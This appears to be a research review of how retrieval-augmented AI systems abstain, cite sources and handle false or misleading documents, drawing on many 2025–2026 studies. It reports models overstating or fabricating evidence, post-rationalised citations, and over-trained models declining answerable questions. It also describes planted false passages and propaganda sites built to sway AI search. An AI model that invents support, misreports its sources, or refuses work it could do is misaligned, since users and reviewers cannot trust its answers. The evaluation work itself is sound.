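These models are now old, and DeclineCraft gives a more recent picture. Besides the 700 answerable questions, it has 300 about features that entered the wiki only after 31 March 2025, when the searchable copy ends. Models could use both their memory and the retrieved passages. The researchers ran 27 models, some with and without extended reasoning, for 40 configurations in all. They counted how often a model acknowledged that it lacked the answer:

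| Retrieval | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search, five passages | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further rounds of search | 46.4% | 69.3% |

One search helped greatly on both counts. But when neither the model's memory nor the passages should have held the answer, the average model still failed to abstain properly in over 40% of cases.

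One question was how many armor points copper horse armor gives. The answer is four, but the searchable pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond. Gemma 4 31B answered that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armor was not a recognised item and so would give zero points. Thakur and colleagues call this "premise denial" and don't count it as abstention, because a model can't infer from an old collection that something doesn't exist today. In legal research, the same error would be telling a lawyer that a statute passed last month doesn't exist.

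The drop in abstention with repeated searching matters for the research agents described earlier, which may search dozens of times. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained after one search about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after searching again it answered with facts about a different creature, the Magma Cube. The test can't separate the effect of extra searches from the effect of extra text. Models were also asked between rounds whether the passages were enough to answer, which may have made them more likely to answer. Still, accuracy rose by less than one point while abstention fell by ten, a poor result for anyone who prefers no answer to a wrong one.

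Larger and newer models were no better at abstaining. In the 13 models that let users switch extended reasoning on and off, using it without retrieval reduced correct abstention in 8 and increased it in none. With retrieval, the effect varied by model. *EARS* (2026) reports that AbstentionBench, a 2025 test, also found that strong reasoning models often answer when they should abstain.

Training a model to abstain more can also make it decline questions it could answer. Trust-Align 3B, a small model, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, against 35.7% for the model it came from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) likewise found models that declined to answer even when the passages contained enough information. Developers should therefore report both how often a model abstains on unanswerable questions and how often it attempts answerable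 ones.

DeclineCraft is limited because it covers one game's wiki, language models wrote and graded the questions, and the prompt included no warning that the game might have changed since the wiki was copied.

In most real work, the documents cover part of a request. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two models three-part questions with reference material that often covered only one or two parts. One question asked about a master's degree: the tuition, the living costs and whether students may work part-time. With no instruction to stay within the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts that the material left out, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. An added instruction to answer only from the material, and to say so where it fell short, cut these rates to 0% and 6%. (The smaller model then also withheld 7% of the answers that the material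 did contain.)

This pilot had only 30 cases, all written by one person, but the instruction is easy to add. Even with it, both models sometimes dropped a qualifier, turning "most programmes require 6.5" into a flat requirement of 6.5. Such instructions also work much less well when a retrieved passage is false, according to Mohammadi's account of *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026).

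### Real sources of the wrong kind

A search can fail even when it finds a page that answers the question, for example if the question is medical and the page is a supplement seller's blog. The largest test of this kind is CiteTrace, a dataset that Seo, Jeong and colleagues built from commercial systems that search the live web (*Verified Misguidance*, 2026).

The researchers took 400 questions from each of 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, for a total of 11,200. They chose communities where answers require expertise and companies have an interest in the outcome, such as medicine, personal finance and home improvement. Between 26 March and 9 April 2026 they put every question to ten models from five providers, with a short neutral prompt that didn't mention citations. The 112,000 responses contained about 1.27 million citations. They then downloaded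 the cited pages where they could, which left 761,495 citations to evaluate.

Each citation received three scores from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counts as a failure:

- **Alignment** compares the purpose of the page with the purpose of the question. A promotional page cited for a simple fact scores 1. This failed in 5.1% of citations.
- **Suitability** depends on the type of publisher and the subject of the page. A forum scores 5 for programming and 1 for medicine. This failed in 27.1%.
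- **Fidelity** is close to support: it records whether the page contains what the model wrote. This failed in 30.6%.

The paper's reported overlaps imply that just over half of all citations failed at least one of these tests, but only 0.42% failed all three. A reviewer who checks only whether pages support claims would therefore miss a large share of the bad citations.

| Model | Unfaithful citations | Citations from unsuitable sources | Answers with at least one failure of any kind |
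|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 89.5% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 33.5% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 94.0% |
| Sonar | 34.1% | 30.0% | 94.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 40.5% | 24.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 84.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% | 96.1% |
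| GPT-5 mini | 44.9% | 14.2% | 89.7% |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku have opposite weaknesses. GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official institutions and 5.3% from blogs and social media, but its statements often went beyond the cited pages. Claude Haiku's statements usually matched the cited pages, but 31.8% of those pages were blogs or social media and only 12.8% were official. All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs.

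Models from the same provider tended to use similar sources. Perplexity's reasoning model had about half the fidelity failures of its ordinary one, but suitability barely changed. This suggests that source choice depends mostly on the provider's search system, though the researchers could not separate the effects of the search and the model inside a closed commercial product.

The fidelity comparison between providers is weaker than it looks in the table. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the researchers took the last two sentences before each citation marker, which can include a sentence the citation wasn't meant to support. For Anthropic, they list the "cited_text" field, which in Anthropic's format holds words quoted from the source. If the researchers gave the judge those quotations instead of the model's own sentences, Anthropic's low failure rate is partly an artefact. The suitability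 scores don't have this problem, because they depend only on the page.

The 30.6% also leaves out some serious errors. In a further 7.1% of citations the model dropped a qualifier or otherwise overstated the source, and in 1.1% the source argued the opposite. Both kinds of error get passing scores, and counting them raises the share of citations that were not fully supported to 38.8%. On the other hand, the label "fabricated", which covers 24.5% of citations, only means that the claim isn't on the cited page. For example, Grok correctly described the structure of an image-recognition model but cited a tutorial that didn't contain the details.

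The suitability rule rates sources by type of publisher, so a blog by a leading cardiologist gets the same score as any other medical blog. The rule also uses the subject of the cited page, not the question. Seo and colleagues report that 38.3% of medical, legal and financial citations came from unsuitable sources, against 21.1% in other subjects. Part of that gap comes from the rule itself, because no source can be rated unsuitable in three of the other subjects (shopping and travel, everyday life, and social and professional matters). Without those three, the rate for the remaining other subjects is about 31%.

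There are three more reasons for caution about the totals:

- A single small model, GPT-4o mini, did all the classification. It agreed well with people on samples of 200 (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.79 and 0.88). But Mohammadi found that a stronger judge more than doubled the rate of added claims in Claude Haiku's answers, from 25% to 56%, so another judge could shift these figures as well.
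- The researchers retrieved only 58.3% of the cited addresses, covering 63.2% of the citations. They call their failure rates lower bounds because forums and blogs often blocked the download. Yet they also lost many PDFs, which are often official or academic documents, and the paper itself concedes that this loss inflates the suitability failures.
- The paper gives two maximum figures for answers with at least one failure, 96% in the abstract and 90% in the introduction. The detailed results support 96%, which is the rate for Grok's reasoning model. The paper describes this as a share of users, but it is a share of one model's answers.

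For Google's two models, 14% to 16% of citations linked to addresses that the researchers could never reach, compared with 2% to 5% for the other models. One model cited an excellent source, a US national climate assessment, but linked to a government site that had shut down months earlier.

The rankings apply to particular versions in one fortnight, and Seo and colleagues warn that they could reverse within a quarter.

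### Promotional and planted pages

Companies want to rank highly in search results, and many now try to get AI systems to cite them too. Marketers call this "generative engine optimisation". The practice is often legitimate, since a manufacturer that publishes clear specifications helps buyers, but it also gives companies a reason to write pages that look like neutral advice.

In CiteTrace, pages whose main purpose was to promote something made up 2.5% of citations. Pages published by private companies made up 21.1%, with little variation between models. Neither figure measures hidden promotion, because much company material is ordinary technical documentation and an advertisement that reads like an explanation would probably count as informative. When asked whether probiotics prevent illness after swimming in dirty water, Perplexity's Sonar cited a commercial probiotics site for several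 health claims that did not appear on the page.

Support doesn't help with this problem. If a paid affiliate writes that a product is the best on the market, and the model repeats the recommendation with a link, the citation supports the claim perfectly. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, use this example and propose four questions for a reviewer:

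1. Does the source have a relationship with the thing in question, such as ownership or sponsorship?
2. Does the answer adopt the source's claim?
3. Does the relationship affect how a reader should interpret the claim?
4. Does the answer disclose the relationship?

An answer has a material omission if the reviewer says yes to the first three questions and no to the last. So an answer can use a manufacturer's figures for battery size if it names the manufacturer as the source. If the evidence doesn't settle one of the questions, the result is "unresolved", and the reviewer shouldn't treat the source as independent. The scheme is a sensible checklist, but Zhou and colleagues tested their software only on synthetic records, so there is no evidence yet of how well reviewers can apply it or how often such omissions occur.

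Propaganda is harder to detect because its publishers have more reason to hide who they are. A network can run many sites that look like local news outlets and fill them with political claims for search engines and AI systems to pick up. The risk is greatest on obscure questions, where few genuine pages compete for the top results. Several sites may also repeat the same claim, which makes it look independently confirmed.

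A check based on the type of source may let through propaganda that imitates news. CiteTrace classifies a page as news if a media outlet published it with a named author and a date, and news gets a passing score in every subject. A convincing imitation of a news site would pass too, so CiteTrace can't show how often propaganda surfaces. A reviewer has to find out who runs the site and whether anyone outside its network reports the same thing.

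## When the model misuses the evidence it has

A model can misreport evidence even when a search returns a good source and exactly the right passage. *The Hallucination Dependence Index* gave four models the patient evidence for 119 lung cancer cases. Another language model judged how much of the output that evidence supported, and the figure ranged from 81.9% to 93.2%.

### Six errors with a correct passage

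The examples in this table use two invented asthma drugs.

| Error | Passage | Model's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Added detail | "Drug A reduced attacks by 12%." | "Drug A reduced attacks by 12% by calming inflamed airways." |
| Dropped qualifier | "Drug A reduced attacks in adults with mild asthma." | "Drug A reduces asthma attacks." |
| Reversed direction | "Attacks were no less frequent on drug A than on placebo." | "Attacks were less frequent on drug A than on placebo." |
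| Merged sources | "Drug A reduced attacks by 12% in adults." Another paper: "Children tolerated drug A well." | "Children tolerate drug A well, and it reduces their attacks by 12%." |
| Wrong number | "Attacks fell from 50 to 44 per 100 patients." | "Attacks fell by 44%." |
| Wrong entity | "Drug B reduced attacks by 30%." | "Drug A reduced attacks by 30%." |

Some of these errors are easy to miss even with the passage open. The added detail may well be true, but the reader can't trace it to the source. The number 44 appears in the passage, so a program that only looks for matching numbers would accept "44%". Both halves of the merged claim have a source, and only someone who reads both papers will notice that neither measured attacks in children.

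An answer that drops a qualifier from its source can mislead even though every remaining word is accurate. In *Position: Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that an answer to a patient can be highly misleading even when all its content is literally accurate and comes from the source documents.

*RAGTruth* (2024), an early attempt to classify such errors, sorts them into four types. An evident conflict is an easily verified contradiction of the passage, such as a wrong number or a misspelled name. A subtle conflict changes the meaning, often by replacing a term with one that implies a different severity, as when "reduced" becomes "prevented". The other two types, also evident and subtle, cover information that the passage neither states nor contradicts. RAGTruth has no separate type for the wrong entity, although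 later schemes do. In *Faithful or Findable?* (2026), for example, the language model that judged claims could give "wrong entity or relation" as the reason a claim failed, alongside overgeneralisation, invented detail and several others.

Error rates vary widely between models. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) covers six models that checked medical answers against supplied evidence. Their reasoning was traceable to that evidence in 97.2% to 100% of cases, but they misread medical terms in 1.4% to 16.0%, ignored part of the relevant evidence in 3.2% to 20.6%, and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't justify in 6.4% to 22.1%. A typical unjustified conclusion was that a passage refuted a claim it didn't contradict. The GPT model had the lowest rate for all three errors.

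Automatic support checkers have particular trouble with added detail. *Faithful by Design* (2026) found that unsupported claims were the most common failure in the clinical trial summaries it examined, and that the automatic score couldn't reliably detect them. The score mostly reflected whether a claim contradicted the source. If a summary lists headaches as a side effect and the trial report never mentions them, the summary doesn't contradict the report, so the score can miss the error.

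Models also leave things out, and an omission gives the reader no claim to check. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) compares summaries of health records that models wrote with and without extra instructions and retrieved definitions. GPT-4o omitted less when it had both, but the small model Phi-4-mini omitted more.

### The right finding about the wrong drug

In *Deceptive Grounding*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) studied the wrong-entity error in medicine. A doctor asks about one drug, the retrieved documents contain a trial of another, and the answer presents that trial's results as evidence about the first. They call this deceptive grounding, a name that describes the effect on the reader and doesn't imply that the model intends to deceive.

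The researchers tested 13 models on a benchmark that varied several conditions in combination. Under the most adversarial conditions, the rate of deceptive grounding ranged from 8% to 87% across models. It reached 86.7% in models with extra medical or biomedical training, and the researchers conclude that specialisation makes the error worse.

Those figures come from stress tests. Caruzzo and colleagues checked 740 drug-disease pairs in a RAG system already in use and found the error in 7.8% of them. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs, probably because few documents about a new drug exist yet, so the search returns more documents about similar drugs.

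An ordinary support check, which compares each claim with its cited passage, can pass an answer that uses evidence about the wrong subject. Suppose the answer to a question about drug A includes the sentence "In a trial of 400 adults, treatment reduced attacks by 30%" and links to a real trial of drug B. The cited passage contains the same sentence, so the checker marks the claim as supported. It can't detect the mismatch because the sentence doesn't name a drug and the checker never receives the question. The reader, who knows the question, will assume that the result is about drug A.

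To find out where the error comes from, Caruzzo and colleagues removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. The misattribution stopped completely, but the models then made up evidence. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) includes an example of such invention. Biomni, a biomedical AI agent, was asked what ChEMBL, a database of drug activity, reports about the heart drug amiodarone and the protein EGFR. ChEMBL has no data on the pair, but Biomni gave a plausible measurement of 10 micromolar and a record number. Anyone who looks up that number will find that the record doesn't exist, whereas in a case of deceptive grounding the same lookup would lead to a real document with the right figures in it.

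Models can also transfer facts from one drug to another when given no documents. For *What's in a Name?* (2026), two annotators examined 70 answers in which models had treated a made-up drug as real. In 55, they found information that belonged to a real drug, usually because the model had mistaken the made-up name for another name for that drug.

Caruzzo and colleagues propose a separate check on whether the cited evidence concerns the drug in the question. By human labels, 97.0% of the cases it flagged were real errors, and it caught 98.7% of all such errors. They write that no existing evaluation framework includes such a check. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a scheme for diagnosing failures in search agents, does list the error as "Entity-Relation Misbinding", where the agent finds a relevant fact and attaches it to the wrong person, role, date or work.

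Search agents also sometimes give the answer to a similar question instead of the one asked. An agent asked who heads a department in 2024 might find a page about 2023 and give that name. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) tested this with questions altered just enough to change the correct answer. The researchers asked agents the original question but gave them true evidence for the altered one. The agents became less accurate and sometimes gave the answer to the altered question. A simple instruction to check every condition in the question reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Because the researchers supplied the misleading evidence themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often a real search would return it.

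### When memory and documents disagree

A retrieved passage may contradict the model's parametric memory, which researchers call context-memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this from conflict between two retrieved passages and from inconsistency within the model's memory. When context and memory conflict, the model can ignore a correct passage because it learned something else in training, or follow a false passage even though it would have answered correctly without it.

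Early experiments pointed to the first error. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages and found that models tended to answer from memory instead of using the altered text. In 2024 Xie and colleagues attributed this to the crude way such tests altered the text. Even leading models readily followed false evidence when it was coherent and convincing, according to the short history in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*. Facts that a model recalls inconsistently turned out to be harder to update through a document.

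Adjusting a single attention head, one of the components that carry information from one part of the text to another, isn't a dependable way to make a model rely less on its memory. Researchers have found some heads that seemed to steer the model towards the document and others that seemed to steer it towards memory. But a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, summarised in *Memory vs. Context?*, found that these heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between document and memory changes slightly.

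In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often models ignore good evidence. They split 1,500 medical questions into 11,007 smaller ones. They also split 3,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, into 24,039. Three models answered each smaller question using only the evidence, using only memory, and using both. The researchers report that memory overrode relevant evidence in 28.4% of the medical cases and 42.3% of the HotpotQA cases.

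These figures probably overstate the problem. The study counts an override when a model fails with the evidence alone but succeeds once it can use memory, which includes cases where a passage is relevant but incomplete and memory correctly fills the gap. The three models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash) are also old, and their medical override rates ranged from 12.5% for Gemini to 38.2% for Llama. Retrieval corrected an error from memory in 38.1% of the medical cases.

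In a contrasting example from the paper, GPT-4o mini correctly answered "Serb" from memory when asked about the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier. When it was given the retrieved documents and allowed to use its memory as well, it answered "Bosnian".

### One edited statement

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, measured how often a false passage leads a model to abandon a correct answer. They first asked a model a question without documents, then gave it a passage with one statement edited to support a particular wrong answer. In their illustration, they changed "Northbridge" to "Southbridge" in "The Aster Institute was founded in Northbridge in 1984" and left everything else the same.

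The main result is the misleading rate:

MR = (1/|K|) × Σ 1[the answer matches the planted answer and not the correct one]

The sum runs over K, the set of questions that the model answered correctly without documents, and |K| is the number of those questions. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Abstentions, wrong answers other than the planted one, and answers that contain both the correct and the planted version add nothing to the sum.

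The model received each passage with one of two instructions. The documents-first instruction was to treat the documents as the primary source of truth and to answer "even if the documents appear mistaken". The permissive instruction was to prefer its own knowledge if the documents conflicted with well-known facts.

Zhou and colleagues tested fifteen systems: seven large models, four small open ones, and four agents already trained by reinforcement learning (rewarded trial and error) to use search. They gave the systems fixed passages instead of live search, so the results don't show how often a real search would bring back false evidence. The table gives misleading rates for TriviaQA and for US medical exam questions, averaged over three positions of the edited statement.

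| System | TriviaQA, permissive | TriviaQA, documents first | Medical exam, permissive | Medical exam, documents first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 8.3% | 20.3% | 9.8% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 15.9% | 8.2% | 18.7% |
| Seven large models, average | 9.8% | 21.9% | 11.1% | 24.0% |
| Four small open models, average | 24.5% | 37.0% | 23.4% | 40.3% |
| Four search agents, average | 37.6% | 48.0% | 40.1% | 49.9% |

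The documents-first instruction raised the rate for every system on every set of questions. The average increase across all fifteen systems ranged from 10.9 percentage points on SearchQA, another trivia set, to 13.5 points on HotpotQA. GPT-5.6 answered 912 of the 1,000 US medical exam questions correctly without documents. It switched from the correct answer to the planted one on about 195 of those 912 questions under the documents-first instruction, compared with about 89 under the permissive instruction. Rates were similar on a set of Chinese medical exam questions.

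Models predictably follow false documents more often when told to follow documents that look mistaken. More worryingly, GPT-5.6 abandoned about one in twelve correct trivia answers even when instructed to prefer well-known facts.

The search agents did worst, following the planted answer in well over a third of cases even under the permissive instruction. Their training may have taught them to rely on whatever a search returns, but they differ from the other systems in too many ways for the experiment to establish this as the cause.

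The test's design limits how far its results apply to ordinary reports. The prompt allowed only a short answer without explanation, so a model couldn't point out that the passage contradicted what it had learned. In a written assessment, that warning would be the most useful response. Each rate also depends on which questions the model could already answer, which makes rankings between models unreliable. The edits were mostly sound. Human reviewers passed 88.1% of a sample of 1,000 on all criteria, and restricting the analysis to those raised the average gap between the instructions slightly, from 12.3 to 12.8 points.

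### Where the statement stands in the text

A false statement misled models most often when it came at the end of the passage. On TriviaQA, under the documents-first instruction, the average misleading rate was 31.4% with the false statement at the beginning, 30.3% in the middle and 37.0% at the end. The order was the same on HotpotQA and SearchQA, though not for every model. In a closer check with two models and 300 questions each, only the effect of the end position under the documents-first instruction was statistically clear.

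The order of whole passages can also matter. In a separate experiment with two small models, Zhou and colleagues placed the entire false passage first, second or fourth among four. Both models adopted its answer most often when it came last, although for one of them the difference between first and last was uncertain under the documents-first instruction. So a developer who sorts passages by search score may also be unintentionally deciding which one influences the answer most.

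### Obedience to documents and reliability

Instructing a model to stick to the documents helps when they lack an answer. In Mohammadi's pilot, a similar instruction nearly eliminated unsupported additions. A false answer in the documents is a different problem.

Take only the questions on which memory and document disagree and one of them is right. Let q be the share in which the document is right. The model follows the document with probability a when the document is right and b when it is wrong, and otherwise answers from memory. Then

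accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − b)

Suppose a stricter instruction raises both a and b by 10 points. If the documents are right in 90% of these conflicts, accuracy rises by 8 points, because the model gains 9 points and loses 1. If they are right in only 40%, accuracy falls by 2 points. An instruction that raises b and leaves a unchanged can only lower accuracy.

The experiment with two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, tested for both effects on 500 trivia questions. The documents-first instruction raised adoption of the false answer from 50.5% to 64.5% for Llama and from 54.2% to 63.8% for Qwen. But when memory was wrong and the passage was correct, the instruction did not measurably help. Llama gave the right answer in 72.4% of those cases under the permissive instruction and 70.4% under the documents-first one, and Qwen in 72.9% and 73.0%. Results from two compressed models may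 not hold for larger systems. Still, the documents-first instruction didn't help the seven large models on TriviaQA with unedited passages either, where they averaged about 90% accuracy under both instructions.

Restricting a model to the supplied documents makes more sense when those documents are the authority. A lawyer who wants a summary of a contract needs the terms of that contract, regardless of what the model has learned about similar ones. The model's memory is also of little use for events after its training.

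A false statement sways some models much more than others. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026) reports a test of seven models on 312 cases in which a genetic change makes a disease resist a therapy. When the researchers added one sentence that falsely attributed a conclusion to the model itself, GPT-4.1's rate of strong, unqualified recommendations for the resisted therapy rose from 6.3% to 55.6%, whereas Claude Opus 5's rose only from 2.6% to 3.9%. The sentence wasn't a retrieved document, so this is only indirect evidence about RAG.

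A chest X-ray experiment by Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts*, shows how the same habit of following documents can both help and harm. A general-purpose image model, LLaVA-1.5, wrote reports on 100 X-rays. It worked first from the image alone, then with the reports on three similar X-rays of other patients, and then with reports that the researchers had deliberately mismatched. They scored the results with clinical F1:

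F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

Here precision (p) is the share of the model's findings that appear in the original radiology report, and recall (r) is the share of that report's findings that the model includes.

| Input | Clinical F1 | Reports with an unsupported finding that also appears in the retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.201 | 0% |
| Image and similar reports | 0.402 | 76% |
| Image and mismatched reports | 0.043 | 98% |

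Chance overlap would account for only about 18% in the last column. Similar reports doubled the F1 score but also led the model to add an unsupported finding to three-quarters of its reports. A developer who tracked F1 alone would have called retrieval a success. In 95% of the reports written with similar cases, the model copied at least eight consecutive words that appeared in another patient's report but not in the correct one. The copied text included the position of a catheter and the phrase "right breast is absent".

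This pilot used an old model that has no special training in radiology and missed most findings under all three conditions, so the scores don't indicate what a modern medical system could achieve. But the researchers identify a cause that could affect other systems. The search matched X-rays by anatomy and imaging technique more than by disease, and it retrieved at least one abnormal case for 24 of the 28 normal X-rays. Errors were also no less common when similarity scores were higher. The error rate was 80% in the least similar quarter of cases and 84% in the most similar.

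Idoko and colleagues also simulated a filter that kept only reports sharing enough diseases with the patient's. It removed 61% of the unsupported findings from the retrieved text without losing any useful coverage. But the filter used the correct diagnoses, which a working system wouldn't have. When they used the model's own reading of the image instead, the share of true findings covered by the remaining reports fell from 60% to 16%.

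## Whether the cited source shaped the answer

In the chest X-ray experiment, the retrieved reports clearly shaped the answers, because the model copied whole phrases from them. Most cited answers contain no such evidence. The model may have answered from parametric memory and then cited a passage that happens to agree, as in the earlier example of Einstein's birthday. Researchers call this post-rationalisation.

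### Three conditions for a faithful citation

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The system retrieved the document and gave it to the model.
2. The document supports the claim.
3. The document causally affected the claim.

Their example is a question about the capital of Germany. The system retrieves one document that reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and another about Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the document about the capital. It may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have produced "Berlin" from memory, as almost any model could, and then matched the word to a document. The output is the same either way, so a reader can't tell which happened. A reader could at least spot the problem if the model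 cited the nightlife document, because that document mentions Berlin without saying it is the capital.

A model can also rely on a document that doesn't support its answer. For example, a document that says Bonn is no longer Germany's capital might help a model arrive at Berlin, even though the document doesn't say that Berlin is the capital.

If a citation is faithful, changing the relevant fact in the cited document should make the model change its statement or reach it another way, such as from memory. Outputs alone can't fully test this, because a model that switches to memory may write the same words. Wallat and colleagues therefore tested another consequence of their definition, that adding irrelevant text shouldn't change the citations as long as the answer stays the same.

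### What "up to 57%" counts

The researchers used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to write cited answers. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, typically about four tokens long, added it to the end of a passage that the model hadn't cited for that phrase, and asked the question again.

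One question was who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*. The researchers added the words "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited that passage along with two others.

| Passage that received the phrase | Doctored cases | Phrase reappeared in the new answer | Model cited the doctored passage for it | Share of reappearances | Share of all doctored cases |
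|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

The paper's abstract reports that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". That figure, 273 out of 476, is the highest of three rates for one model, and it covers only cases in which the model repeated a phrase the researchers had planted. It doesn't estimate how many ordinary citations are post-rationalised. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) applies the figure even more broadly, to citations in "current attributed RAG systems".

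Command R+ can also attach several citations to one phrase. In the *Rocky* example, the other two citations may well have been genuine, but the case still counts as post-rationalisation.

Perhaps some of the doctored passages did supply the answer. To check, the researchers took the 679 cases in which the model had cited a doctored passage and gave it that passage alone. It produced the original phrase in 115 of them (17%), compared with 261 (38%) when it had all the passages it originally cited. Most doctored passages were therefore poor sources. But the 38% is itself low, and the researchers suggest that unstable text generation may be part of the reason. Anyone who tests reliance by rerunning a question has to allow for answers that change on their own. (The earlier preprint, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), has the same headline rates without this check.)

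### A smaller effect in a second model

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Each sentence had to end with exactly one citation, so a doctored passage could gain a citation only at another passage's expense. They also subtracted a control:

effect of planting = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | words not planted)

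In their main test the control is zero by design, because they planted words only in passages that the model had left uncited.

In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer and cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

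The citation moved in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other Wikipedia-based sets, and 2.9% on a set based on web pages. These rates cover all doctored cases, so the comparable figure for Command R+ is 39%, not 57%. The rule of one citation per sentence may explain part of the remaining gap, since Command R+ could cite a doctored passage without dropping a good one.

Khan and Bhuyan sum up their result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia questions. Like the 57%, that goes too far, because the test measures how often planted words attract a citation. They also concede that a model that moved its citation may have been following its instruction to answer only from the passages, since the doctored passage did contain the planted words. Nobody checked the cases by hand to see how often that explanation fits. The planted words always came at the end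 of the passage, which is also where false statements misled models most in RAG-Stress.

The same study tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from this model by rewarding correct answers. None did measurably better than the original model, although the samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. One did slightly worse on the web-page questions. The agents worked from fixed passages instead of searching for themselves, so they may behave differently in normal use.

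Command R+ and Qwen2.5 both date from 2024. The experiments make it likely that post-rationalisation occurs in two quite different models, but they don't show how often it happens in the commercial systems people use now.

### Inside one model's decision to cite

Researchers can also examine the computation itself, which requires a model whose internal values they can read and change. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B in *How Do LLMs Cite?*.

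The researchers ran each question twice. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", one prompt contained the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." and the other contained an irrelevant sentence of the same form. In both prompts, they told the model to cite the document if it used it, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. After the word "Kampala", the model could either open a citation with a square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers compared the raw scores that the software uses to calculate the probabilities of these two tokens.

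Next they swapped activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes each token. They took the activations at one point in the run with the relevant document, put them into the same point of the other run and let the model continue. The effect of a swap is

(score gap after the swap − gap with the irrelevant document) / (gap with the relevant document − gap with the irrelevant document)

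Suppose the bracket scores 4 points higher than the full stop with the relevant document and 4 points lower with the irrelevant one. If a swap reduces that 4-point deficit to 2, it has restored (−2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 25% of the preference for citing. The researchers also made swaps in the other direction to see what would prevent a citation.

No single component controlled citing. Disrupting one particular attention head removed over 60% of the preference for a citation, but restoring any one head usually brought back only 10% to 30%.

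The most revealing swap was at the word "Uganda" in the question. The question's text is the same in both runs, yet swapping the activations at that word was enough to restore or break the citation, probably because they encode whether the name has already appeared in the document. Activations at the answer, "Kampala", had less influence, although they would be expected to matter most if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite depends heavily on matching names between the document and the question.

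To test whether these components affect citing, the researchers strengthened or weakened their output. Strengthening them by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, and weakening them removed 9 of 13 unwanted ones. On HotpotQA, where a correct answer must cite every required document and no others, strengthening them raised the success rate from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

The evidence comes from one small model, and the main experiment used one-sentence documents and short factual questions. In that setting, matching names is a good way to recognise a relevant document. The irrelevant documents were about something else entirely, so the paired runs don't show what the model would do with a document that names Uganda but says nothing about its capital. The researchers didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how often it ignored the document it cited.

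### Tests an auditor can run

An auditor who can't see inside a model can still change its input. Suppose a report cites a press release for the claim that Deloitte refunded A$97,587.

| Test | Example | Why an unchanged claim proves little |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cited passage | Delete the press release | Another passage, or the model's memory, may supply the same figure |
| Replace it with an irrelevant one | Insert a passage of similar length about school meals | The same, though the number and order of passages stay constant |
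| Change one fact | Edit the refund to A$61,240 | The model may reject a figure that conflicts with its memory |

A claim that changes to match an edited passage is much better evidence that the source shaped the answer. If the new answer gives A$61,240, a number that appears nowhere else, the model almost certainly took it from the edited passage. A claim that disappears after the passage is removed is slightly weaker evidence, because any change to the prompt can alter the wording of an answer.

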